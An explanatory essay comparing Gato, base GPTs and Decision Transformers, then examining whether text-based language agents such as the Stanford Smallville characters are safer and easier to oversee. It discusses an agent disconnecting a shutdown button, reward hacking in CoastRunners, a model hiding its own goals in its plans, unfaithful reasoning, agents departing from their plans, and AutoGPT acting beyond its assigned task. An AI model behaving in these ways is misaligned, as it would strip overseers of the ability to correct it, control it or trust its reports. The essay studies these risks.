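Setting every $m_l$ to 1 gives the ordinary loss of a base GPT. According to DeepMind's own summary, *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the mask $m_l$ is meant to make Gato predict only actions and text.

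For example, a sequence might have two camera tokens followed by two tokens that make up an action. If the network gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5, the four penalties, using natural logarithms, would be 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69. The full loss is their sum, 3.00, while the masked loss counts only the two action tokens and comes to 0.92. Training on the full loss would push hardest to improve the worst prediction, that of the second camera token, while training on the masked loss would not target that prediction.

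A base GPT therefore learns to predict both the people it imitates and their surroundings. A transcript from a ticket office trains it to predict the clerk, the customer and the fares on the clerk's screen. This is why the booking agent's scaffold has to stop the text after a search request. Otherwise, the model might well continue with a plausible list of trains that don't exist. Gato was not trained to predict camera images or joint readings, so it could not continue an episode by itself in this way.

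One small exception is that Gato is trained to predict text even when the text is part of an observation. Gato's layers may still hold information about what will happen next, since anticipating a falling block helps in choosing a torque. But training encourages this only as far as it improves the actions.

This makes the GPT better equipped than Gato for planning in one respect. A scaffold could have it predict what would follow from buying the 07:15 ticket and from buying the 08:45 before acting. So having a robot arm doesn't by itself make Gato the more agent-like system. The mask is also easy to change. Reed and colleagues mention predicting observations as a possible next step, and a developer who post-trains a GPT on sample conversations could mask the customer's words.

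### Whose behaviour each system copies

Apart from the mask, Gwern's description of the objective is right. Gato's documentation classes it as "behavior cloning", the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict what an expert did in each situation. A base GPT likewise learns to predict what people wrote. The two systems differ mostly in the behaviour they copy.

Gato's data records actions in a form that can be carried out directly. A token stands for a torque, and sending that torque to the robot arm moves it. In Gwern's recipe example, the training data contains only what the cook wrote afterwards. A GPT that continues the recipe imitates somebody writing about cooking, and a person or a machine still has to do the cooking. This difference disappears when the action is to produce text, such as computer code, chess notation or a request to a tool. The comparison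 with Gato is therefore most accurate for the coding and booking agents that people actually build.

The 80% filter is another difference. If $R$ is the score of a recorded episode and $R^*$ the expert's score, Gato learned roughly

$$p(a \mid h,\; R \ge 0.8\,R^*),$$

the action that an agent takes in episodes that go well. Nobody filtered the web in this way, so a GPT's data include competent and incompetent work side by side. Gwern used this to explain an old habit among people who write prompts, who would assert that the text was the work of an expert. Such a statement makes the model more likely to continue the way competent writers do. With a GPT, then, the prompt can raise or lower the quality of the behaviour, while for Gato the filter fixed much of it before training began.

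The origin of Gato's data also matters for the shutdown dispute. Gato's own training used no reward, although Goldstein had contrasted Gato with agents that pursue a goal without training on a reward function. Reed and colleagues describe the training as purely supervised, with rewards used earlier to train the specialists and choose which episodes to keep. Those earlier rewards could still pass a mistake on to Gato. If a specialist had learned to flip a Lego block instead of stacking it, its episodes would score high, pass the filter and teach Gato to flip blocks.

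Agents other than language agents can also be given goals in English. Gato's training included 46 levels of BabyAI, a set of simple grid-world games in which the player follows written instructions, and Gato scored over 80% of expert level on nearly all of them. Its goal in those games was a sentence in its input, as the booking agent's is.

Some of Gato's safety also came from outside its weights. According to its documentation, measures built by the designers of the robot environments control the physical risks. Like a spending limit in the booking agent's code, these measures would still work if somebody replaced the network.

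### Asking for a score or showing an example

Gwern called a GPT a "goal-conditioned" imitation learner, and conditioning can work in more than one way. The best-known version comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, who trained a GPT-style network on records of games and simulated movement. Before each state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, they inserted the total reward still to come in that episode:

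$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step.

The network learns to predict only the actions. To use it, a person enters a target score, such as 10 points. If the first action earns 3, the program lowers the target to 7 and the network predicts the next action. The target works as a prompt, and a user could also enter a low one to make the network play poorly.

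Chen and colleagues trained the same network without the scores to see how much they help. On a scale where 100 is a professional player's level, the network reached 267.5 on the Atari game Breakout with the scores and 138.9 without them, though the Breakout results varied a great deal between training runs. On Pong, it reached 106.1 with the scores and 85.2 without them. Both versions did very badly on Seaquest and Qbert, with a negligible difference between them.

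The Decision Transformer paper also tests imitating only the best episodes, which is close to what Gato's builders did. On one simulated hopping task, imitating the top 10% of the data scored 65.9, imitating all of it scored 63.9, and the Decision Transformer scored 67.6. Filtering the data before training and asking the model for a high score afterwards can have similar effects, at least when data are plentiful.

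Users normally prompt Gato with a demonstration rather than a target score, and the network continues in the same way. The one exception in the paper is an experiment in which the researchers trained Gato further on block stacking and supplied each episode's score instead of discarding failed episodes. Later systems have mixed the two approaches. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes successors of the Decision Transformer that use demonstrations as prompts or condition on future states.

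| | Gato | Base GPT | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Decoder-only transformer with an image encoder | Decoder-only transformer | Decoder-only transformer with encoders for scores, states and actions |
| Tokens it learns to predict | Text and actions | All of them | Actions |
| Behaviour in the data | Mostly successful episodes by specialist agents | Writing by people of every level of skill | Episodes by game and simulation agents of mixed skill |
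| What selects a behaviour | A demonstration | Any text | A target score |

All three systems predict what a successful agent would do, which isn't always what would succeed. In its chapter on Decision Transformers, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their central limitation as difficulty with "trajectory stitching", which means combining good parts of different episodes into one that is better than any of them.

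The difference may have a safety benefit, according to a forum post called *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*. It imagines a player of an Atari game whose supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing a shutdown button, which would reduce the player's reward to zero. The player can disconnect the button. A system that maximises reward would do so at once. A predictor follows Bayes' rule instead:

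$$p(\text{action} \mid \text{success}) \propto p(\text{success} \mid \text{action})\; p(\text{action}).$$

Suppose that 1% of the recorded players disconnected the button, and that players win half of the games in which nobody shuts them down. Disconnecting the button raises the chance of winning from 49.5% to 50%. About 1.01% of winners would then have disconnected it, barely more than the 1% of all players. A predictor conditioned on winning would therefore almost always leave the button connected.

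One of the objections commenters on the post raised to this argument was that a user might ask for a score higher than any in the data, and a network that generalised well might predict that such a score requires disconnecting the button. The post's writer expected an action that is rare in the data to stay rare, but was unsure how models generalise in such cases.

Another commenter asked where the recorded games come from. If a reinforcement-learning agent produced them, it may already have discovered the benefit of disconnecting, and the predictor will copy that behavior. Gato's data came from agents that had been searching for higher scores, whereas most of a base GPT's data came from people, who have many other aims. This difference gives Goldstein's side a better reason to worry about Gato than the one in the thread, although it disappears if developers later train the GPT by reinforcement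 learning.

### GPT-2 at the chessboard

Gwern's example of a text model that had become a player was GPT-2 trained on chess games. *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how he asked Gwern whether GPT-2 could learn chess from written records of games, and how Shawn Presser had a working version within a week. The model received moves as text, such as "e2e4" for a pawn moving from e2 to e4, and never received a picture of the board. The text it predicted next was its move.

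Alexander, who says he plays chess once every couple of years, beat GPT-2. The model lost its queen because his moves happened to resemble a standard opening and it gave the standard reply, which in this position put the queen where he could take it. In early games, Presser found that the model tended to make an illegal move around move eleven. Gwern thought a major difficulty was that the model had to reconstruct the position from the list of moves, and suggested training on pairs of positions and moves, which is the form Gato's data take.

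The version Presser released was trained on more than 3 million games, each labelled with its result and the players' ratings. These labels make it closer to a Decision Transformer than to Gato.

Presser's experiment supports Gwern's view that the data make the difference between a GPT that writes and one that plays chess, since Presser didn't have to change GPT-2's architecture. But he did have to train its weights on a huge number of games, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 could already play. Stronger evidence that a model designed for writing can also play came in 2023, when Nicholas Carlini reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was designed to write English, played at roughly the level of skilled human players. He didn't yet have a precise measure of its strength.

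One of Alexander's readers pointed out that GPT-2 was predicting how the game would continue, so if its opponent blundered, it might predict bad moves from both players and play badly itself. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a later experiment with a small GPT trained on chess, suggests that something like this does happen. The experimenter trained a simple classifier to estimate White's skill from the network's internal numbers. In normal games, it correctly classified players as low or high skill 90.5% of the time. When the game began with random moves, it labelled 99.4% of the players as low-skilled, so the network was apparently predicting a weak player's moves.

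If the network itself had made the random-looking moves, they would have appeared in the same place in its input and had the same effect. A chess GPT that blunders may therefore play worse afterward.

### When a model's own actions become evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that this is a general problem with using a predictor as an agent. In a variant of their two-box example, a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A network trained on records of these games correctly learns that the expert opens each door half the time, and that the prize is always behind the door the expert opens.

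Now the network plays without being given the prize's location. It picks door 1 with probability 1/2. In the data, the prize was always behind door 1 when that door was opened, so after picking door 1, the network assigns probability 1 to finding the prize there. The correct probability is still 1/2, because the network's choice, unlike the expert's, was random and carried no information about the prize.

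Write $\theta$, in this example only, for the location of the prize, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what the player then observes. Ordinary prediction updates on both:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

Ortega and colleagues argue that an agent should treat its own action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which removes the middle factor:

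$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The agent then learns from what its action brings about and draws no conclusion from having taken it.

With two doors, the mistake ends when the door opens, but in a repeated game it can last much longer. Another of their examples has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which is best but picks it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a predictor plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss is evidence against machine 3, because it is three times as likely if the machine is a bad one. But the predictor treats its own play as if the expert had made it, and the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best. Together, these two factors double the odds that machine 3 is the best rather than any other particular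 machine, so the more the predictor loses on a machine, the more likely it is to play it again.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds. The ordinary predictor settled on the best machine in one run and mostly played bad ones in the other two. The corrected version tried more machines at first and was mainly playing the best one by the end of all three runs.

Gato and a base GPT are both open to this problem because each receives its own past actions as ordinary tokens. Gato's mask doesn't prevent it, because the mask affects which tokens the network learns to predict, and the actions remain in its input. The symptoms differ a little. A GPT could generate text saying the prize is there before opening the door. Gato doesn't predict what is behind the door, but it would next act like a player who has found the prize.

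How badly this problem affects either system depends on how much the people or agents in the data knew that the network can't observe. Reed and colleagues acknowledge the problem in Gato's case, where the hidden fact may be which task it is facing. If Gato happens to take a few actions that suit another task, it could continue with the wrong task. A successful demonstration at the start largely identifies the right one, but only a short part of it may fit in the context window. In preliminary tests with different kinds of prompt, performance was much the same.

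The writers in a GPT's training data knew much that they didn't write down. Suppose the booking agent writes that the traveller has a railcard, without having asked. In the training data, clerks mostly wrote this when they knew it was true. At later steps the agent therefore treats its own sentence as evidence of a railcard, and it may buy a discounted ticket that the traveller can't use. Ortega and colleagues give a similar invented conversation, in which a fast-food assistant keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it to tacos.

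They also note that the error becomes small when observations reveal the hidden facts. In the booking example, a scaffold that looked up the traveller's profile before each purchase would reveal them, so the same weights could be more or less prone to the error depending on the software around them. For Gato, a window long enough to hold a full demonstration might help in the same way.

To correct the error in training, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the network act for itself, asking an expert what they would have done at that point, and penalising the network for giving the expert's choice a low probability. Recorded data can't be used for this, because each record continues from the expert's action rather than the network's. Neither Gato nor a base GPT was trained this way. Reinforcement learning also lets a model act and scores the results, so models trained heavily with it may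 be less prone to the error.

### Robots that start from a language model

Gato learned text, images and movement together from scratch. Vision-language-action models, a common design in 2025 and 2026, start with a network that already handles images and text. Developers then train it further to output robot actions, as *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains.

OpenVLA is the closest of these to Gwern's view of a GPT as a potential agent. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes how OpenVLA's developers joined Llama 2, a language model, to two image encoders and trained the result on robot demonstrations. They turned each component of a movement into tokens, much as Gato's builders had. They kept next-token prediction as the objective, so a network that had already learned to continue text learned to continue a robot's movements.

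Other models depart from GPT's design. The model π0 has a separate "action expert" alongside its vision-language network. The expert learns by flow matching, which gradually transforms random numbers into a smooth stretch of movement, instead of choosing the next token from a vocabulary. Its successor, π0.5, learned from robot demonstrations mixed with pictures and text unrelated to robots. So a pretrained language model can be a good starting point for a robot, but both models still needed data about movement, and π0 also needed a new component.

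Some recent systems predict future images as well as actions, which also removes the difference that Gato's mask made. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) calls them world action models. DreamZero, for example, generates video and actions together.

The household project used both approaches that Goldstein and Gwern argued about. Its developers built a policy on π0.5 for a competition in simulated housework. They then found that GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, could solve some tasks that their trained policy could not. They gave 14 tasks to an agent built on Astra. In such systems, a language model may choose among learned skills, write code to control the robot or direct a lower-level policy.

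This result suggests that language agents and trained robot policies have some abilities in common. It doesn't show that the two are the same thing, since the developers kept π0.5 for the remaining tasks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, which tested Astra as a controller, likewise notes that general models can now issue actions directly from a robot's observations, but that their reliability varies by task. The household entry also offers no evidence about safety, because two controllers that can both clear a table may still act differently when someone's hand is in the way.

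## The Stanford generative agents, whose beliefs and goals are stored as text

Goldstein thought language agents would improve on Gato, and his best example was the Stanford generative agents. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) created 25 characters who live in Smallville, a simulated town that resembles the video game The Sims. One model, the gpt3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT, produces the behaviour of all 25.

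The characters differ because they have different text. Each starts from a paragraph the researchers wrote. John Lin's describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy. The software splits the paragraph into phrases and stores each phrase as a memory. At each step of the game, the model produces a sentence such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal", and the software turns it into movement on the screen. Park and colleagues write about the characters as if they were people, but say this is shorthand and does not imply genuine agency.

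### Choosing which memories reach the model

Every character has a memory stream, a list of sentences that records what the character has done and observed. Isabella works in a café, so her list might include a sentence about setting out pastries and another about planning a Valentine's Day party with her friend Maria. The list soon outgrows the model's context window. Park and colleagues add that the full list can distract the model, which is a reason to select memories even when they would all fit.

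The software selects memories by giving each one a score with three parts. Recency is $0.995^t$, where $t$ is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory is created. It gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance measures how similar in meaning the memory is to the current situation. The software computes it by turning both into lists of numbers and taking the cosine of the angle between them.

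These three quantities have different ranges, so the software rescales each to run from 0 to 1 across the whole stream:

$$\tilde{x}(m) = \frac{x(m) - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}, \qquad \text{score}(m) = \tilde{x}_{\text{recency}}(m) + \tilde{x}_{\text{importance}}(m) + \tilde{x}_{\text{relevance}}(m).$$

The formula allows a different weight for each part, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The highest-scoring memories go into the prompt until it is full.

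Suppose a customer asks Isabella what she is doing on 14 February, and two of her memories are that she is planning a party and that the refrigerator is empty. In this invented example, the memories in her stream have recency scores from 0.786 (for one last retrieved 48 hours ago) to 1, importance scores from 1 to 9, and relevance scores from 0.50 to 0.90.

| | Planning a party | Empty refrigerator |
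|---|---|---|
| Recency | 24 hours: 0.887, rescaled to 0.47 | 1 hour: 0.995, rescaled to 0.98 |
| Importance | 7, rescaled to 0.75 | 3, rescaled to 0.25 |
| Relevance | 0.86, rescaled to 0.90 | 0.60, rescaled to 0.25 |
| Score | 2.12 | 1.48 |

The party memory scores higher overall, although the refrigerator memory is more recent. Because of the rescaling, a memory's score also depends on what else is in the stream. If Isabella's stream included something last retrieved a week ago, the party memory's recency score would rise from 0.47 to 0.80.

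A sentence in the stream can therefore count as one of a character's beliefs and still have no effect on what the character does next. Tom, another resident, said in an interview that he wasn't sure there was a Valentine's Day party, but that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party. The software had retrieved his plan for the party but not his memory of hearing about it.

### Reflection and planning

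Agents that drew only on their observations answered some questions poorly. When a user asked Klaus, a student, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he only ever met in passing, because Wolfgang appeared most often in his memories.

The researchers addressed this with a process called reflection. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software sends the model the 100 latest memories and asks for three high-level questions about them. It retrieves memories relevant to each question, then asks the model for general conclusions and the memories that support them. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. The software adds these conclusions to the stream, where later reflections can use them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shares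 his interest in research.

Without a plan, a character can repeat the same action. When the model was prompted only for what Klaus should do at a given moment, it had him eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. The software therefore prompts the model for a plan of the whole day in five to eight parts, breaks it down into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes, and stores it in the stream. When a character notices something, the software uses the model to determine whether the character should react. If so, the software generates a new plan from that point on.

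This was enough for some coordination. The researchers gave Isabella the intention to hold a party, and within two game days 12 other characters had heard about it, of whom five came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had other commitments, while four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. So characters did not always act on the interest they expressed.

### Removing the parts

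To find out how much each part contributed, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two game days about their self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. For each character, the full agent and three reduced versions with access to less of the memory stream answered the same questions. A person hired online also watched a replay of the character's life and answered in the character's voice. Then 100 other people ranked the five sets of answers by how believable they were. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating players of multiplayer games.

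| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human worker | 22.95 |
| Agent without reflections, plans or observations | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. With TrueSkill's default settings, the ratings imply that the full agent would beat the version without any memory about 93% of the time, and the version without reflections about 69% of the time. The paper describes the first gap as eight standard deviations, which makes it sound larger than it is, because TrueSkill's deviation measures uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as more rankings come in.

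All four versions of the agent used the same model, so the differences between them come from the scaffold. Park and colleagues point out that the experiment probably understates these differences, because even the reduced versions based their answers on a life that the full agent had lived. But the experiment measured how believable the answers were, not whether the agents acted on their stored goals or were safe.

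The model also influenced the characters in ways their text didn't call for. Post-training seems to have made them too polite and cooperative. Isabella rarely turned down other characters' suggestions for the party, even when they didn't suit her, and over time she took on interests that weren't in her description. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a detail about the economist of the same name that came from the model's training data. Park and colleagues expect such agents to inherit any flaws in the underlying model, and think that fixing those flaws fundamentally requires a better model.

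### The argument that text makes agents safer

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, uses Smallville as its main example. They argue that an agent of this type behaves as though it had beliefs and desires, which people already know how to interpret, and that this eases three problems in aligning AI systems with human intentions. In an early version posted on a web forum, they wrote that such agents "have desires and beliefs". In the later version, they wrote only that the agents "function as though" they do, which is enough for the safety argument.

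In the Lego example from the shutdown paper, the reward failed to capture what the designers wanted, a problem called reward misspecification. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also cite CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a system earned points for hitting targets along the course. The system learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. A developer could simply tell a language agent to try to win the race. This solution assumes that the written sentence is the agent's goal and that the model interprets it as the developer meant.

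The second problem, goal misgeneralization, can arise even when the reward is right. The system does well in training by pursuing a goal that differs from the intended one, and the difference appears only in new circumstances. In one experiment that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, a system learned to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. In a new setting with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. They expect a language agent to collect only as many keys as it needs, because it works out a new plan from its written goal. This assumes that the agent keeps reasoning from the goal in unfamiliar situations instead of repeating behavior it learned in training.

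Uninterpretability is the difficulty of telling why a neural network does what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model inside a language agent is hard to interpret, but so are the neurons in a human brain, and people still explain one another's actions by their reasons. If an agent's beliefs, goals and plans are stored in a file, an overseer can read them and stop a dangerous plan. This works only if the text drives the agent's actions and leaves out nothing important.

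They also illustrate what the argument could mean for the risk that people permanently lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They start from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplies four probabilities. These are that safe systems will be much harder to build than similarly capable unsafe ones, that some systems will then seek power, that this will permanently disempower humanity, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe:

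$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10.$$

Dividing the first and third figures by ten and halving the second gives 0.05%, which makes the catastrophe about 200 times less likely. Milder reductions give 1.9%, or about five times less likely. The size of the benefit therefore depends almost entirely on how far the three assumptions hold, and the calculation provides no evidence about that.

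### Objections and replies

#### Aims that the text does not show

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the possibility that a much more capable model, which they call GPT-10, develops goals of its own. If asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. They reply that the model has no information that its outputs control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone and no way to work out which answers would serve its goals. Since its weights don't change while the agent runs, it would also have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

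The reply about what the model knows fits Smallville, where the model gets a question about whether John should react to seeing his son on a walk, but not the ticket-booking agent, whose prompt lists the tools the model can use. A commenter on the argument also thought a capable model would recognise the loop from its prompts, for example because they contained its own earlier attempts at the problem.

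The same commenter argued that a model might not need to store a scheme. If similar contexts always lead it to the same plan, it can work the plan out again at every call without writing it down. This seems to be the stronger objection. The characters in Smallville became overly polite without any stored instruction to be polite, because the tendency was in the weights. A harmful tendency could persist in the same way.

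Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest that developers could keep using a model such as GPT-4 and improve only the agent's memory, tools and speed. But agents already run on much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra. Their other suggestion is to have a model like GPT-4 check every plan and block the dangerous ones. That could help when the danger is visible in the plan's text, but it is less useful when the text looks harmless and the agent then does something harmful.

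#### Text that means something else

Another commenter questioned whether stored English means what it appears to mean. BabyAGI, a hobbyist agent from 2023, keeps a list of tasks. The commenter imagined adding code that stores the opposite of each task and reverses it when the agent retrieves it. The file would then contain "Do not write a poem about existential risk", but the agent would still write the poem.

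The reply in defense of the paper was that the argument needs only a translation that people can work out from the agent's architecture, even if the stored sentences don't have their ordinary meaning. In this example, anyone who found the reversing code would know how to read the list.

That answers the example, because the reversal happens in ordinary code. But the effect of a sentence also depends on how the model responds to it, which nobody can work out by reading the weights. An overseer can tell from the architecture where a sentence will go, but the architecture doesn't fully determine what the sentence will make the agent do.

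The forum post *Scaffolded LLMs* gives some examples of the second problem. Certain strings of text, known as glitch tokens, produced bizarre behaviour in some GPT-3 models, although more recent models don't have these particular flaws. The writer also spent a few hours looking for phrases that would look innocent to a casual reader but make a simple agent misbehave, and found none. Ordinary ambiguity may be a more common problem. According to one user, AutoGPT was supposed only to find people advertising tax-avoidance schemes, but even though its instruction was readable, it went on to try to report them to the UK tax authority.

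#### Models trained to act

Some critics expected developers to train the models themselves to act as agents, so that the goals would no longer be only in the text. The reply was that such a system might not be the type of agent the paper defends, and that only some designs are safer, which is the narrower claim mentioned earlier.

Narrowing the claim makes it easier to defend but weakens the estimate of risk, which depends on developers widely using the safer designs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect them to do so because language agents are more capable than rival systems, easier to use and easier to understand. But a developer could keep the text files and still train the model to act. Such an agent would have both a written goal and trained habits, and its safety would depend partly on which one it follows when they conflict.

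#### Reasons that are not the real reasons

A further worry is that the reasoning a model writes before it answers may leave out something that influenced the answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for a conclusion suggested by a hint in the prompt, without mentioning the hint. They reply that nobody would give a language agent such biased prompts, and that the effect did not appear when they tried similar prompts on GPT-4.

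The first half of this reply seems too optimistic, because an agent's prompts contain whatever it has come across, including other people's opinions. Isabella's prompts contained many party suggestions, which apparently changed what she said she liked. The second half of the reply is evidence about only one model.

### Editing the text to see whether behaviour follows

All three parts of the safety argument assume that stored text drives the agent's behaviour. Smallville offers some informal support for this. Users could give a character an order by posing as its "inner voice". When a user told John to run for election, he decided to run and told his family. A proper test would edit only the stored text.

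The text could fail such a test by having no effect, or an effect that doesn't match its meaning. It might also work as expected while something else in the model influences the agent too, which is the hardest possibility to rule out. For example, swapping London for Glasgow in the booking agent's prompt could show that the agent uses its instructions, but not that it uses only those.

#### Plans

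The largest of these studies, *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026), covers 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming agents, with four models. The tasks came from two benchmarks of software problems, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and the plan in the agents' instructions had eight variations.

A standard plan helped the agents solve more problems, and a poor plan hurt them more than having no plan, so the text did affect their behavior. But having a plan in the context did not ensure that an agent followed it. The agents also violated their plans, and periodic reminders reduced the violations and improved the results.

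When the instructions contained no plan, the agents fell back on workflows they had learned in training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. This matters for the claim about goal misgeneralization because, even when the task was explicit, some of an agent's procedure came from habit rather than from reasoning about the goal, and nobody could have found that habit by reading the prompt.

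The plans in that study came from the instructions, whereas the characters in Smallville wrote their own. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a program to check whether an agent's actions follow the structure of its announced plan. It notes that most tests of agents record only whether the task succeeded, and an agent can succeed by luck or by remembering the answer. An overseer who approves a plan needs to know whether the agent will follow it, even if another route would also complete the task.

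*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) looks for the plan's influence inside the network. The researchers replay two versions of the agent's history with the same actions and observations, one that includes the exchange in which the agent wrote a plan and one that leaves it out. They compare the network's internal numbers at each step. Before the plan appears, the numbers differ by less than $10^{-8}$, so the replay works properly.

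After that point, a difference is harder to interpret because the version with the plan is also longer, and the later text sits at different positions. To find out whether the plan's content matters, the study recommends also comparing it with filler of the same length and with shuffled plans. Even then, a difference in internal numbers would not show that the agent acts differently.

#### Past experience

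Some agents store records of earlier tasks to do better on later ones. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tests whether agents use these records by altering both the originals and condensed versions of them, then checking whether the agents' behaviour changes. The agents benefited from the records overall but often failed to use them faithfully, especially the condensed versions.

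Reflections in Smallville are also condensed experience. An overseer would probably want to read them most, since one sentence about Klaus's dedication to research is more informative than a hundred observations of him in the library. If the result holds for agents of that type, the most readable part of the memory may be a poor guide to what the agent will do. The Smallville ablation seems to be evidence against this, because removing reflections made the answers less believable. But text can improve an agent's answers on average even if the agent doesn't respond correctly when someone changes the text.

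#### Steps of reasoning

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests models on tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into a final decision. For example, a model might mark a student's answer on three criteria, then add up the marks. Suppose it gives 2, 1 and 2, a total of 5. If an experimenter changes the first mark to 0, a model that relies on the marks should now give 3. If it still gives 5, the written marks did not determine its decision.

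The researchers either correct a mistake in the model's intermediate result and check whether the decision improves, or make a counterfactual change that should lead to a different decision. The counterfactual test is probably more revealing, because a model given a corrected result could ignore the marks and reach the right decision by going back to the student's answer.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. It replaces one step of an agent's reasoning, $s_k$, with a thought that contradicts it, $s'_k$, and has the agent generate all the later steps afresh. It then compares the new answer with the original. In the previous section's notation, the intervention is $\mathrm{do}(s_k = s'_k)$.

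An unchanged answer could mean that the written reasoning had no effect on it. But the agent might also have noticed the false step and corrected it in later steps, in which case the text did drive its behaviour. Someone would have to read those later steps to tell which happened. Correcting the step might even be safer, because an agent that acted on any sentence inserted into its reasoning would be easy to hijack.

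*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) similarly warns, citing earlier research, that an agent's written plans and its reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications after the fact rather than causes of what it does. AI developers now generally treat written reasoning as useful for spotting problems but not as a complete or fully reliable account of why a model acted.

### Whether the architecture makes a planner

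Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also claim that the scaffold turns a model that can reason into a "full-fledged" planning agent. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) checks such claims with tasks written in ordinary language. Each task has a formal description, hidden from the agent, of which actions are possible and what they do. Some tasks have no solution, which a competent planner should recognise. In one part of the test, agents must use tools to reach the goal, and the attempt ends if they try even one action that isn't possible in the current situation. The study found little evidence that either prompting strategies or agent architectures make these systems competent at planning.

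This is consistent with the results from Smallville, where a plan only had to be believable. Writing down a plan for Klaus's day stopped him from eating lunch three times, but the test didn't require every step to be possible, and some characters walked into shops that had already closed.

Hirzel and Jabbarvand conclude that developers should train models to follow the plans in their instructions instead of training particular plans into them. If that worked, agents would come closer to what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, in which readable text reliably guides what an agent does. But that reliability would come from the model's training, so an agent with the same text files and a different model might not have it.

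## One model, two scores: how surrounding software changed results on ARC-AGI

Park and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold in Smallville while keeping the model the same, but people judged only how believable the characters' answers were. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games, is a stricter test of how much a scaffold matters. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds and published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day.

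### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and replies with one move, either a key press, a click on a cell or an undo. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. Later levels combine elements from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowledge of the world helps little. Ten people tried each game, and at least two of them completed it on first contact. The best model in March 2026 scored 0.50%.

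The score depends on efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the system takes $a$, the level scores $(h/a)^2$, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and an unfinished level scores zero. So a system could score 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more moves than the baseline, or by playing some games well and never finishing others.

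### What the second harness kept

Users can set how much private reasoning Astra produces before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six settings.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
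| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum reasoning to 80 points at low reasoning.

Most of the gap probably comes from unfinished games rather than wasted moves. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at each of the six settings, there were 480 combinations of game and setting. Both harnesses solved only 167 of these, although the adapter's scores were close to 100% throughout.

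With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it compacts long conversations instead of cutting them off.

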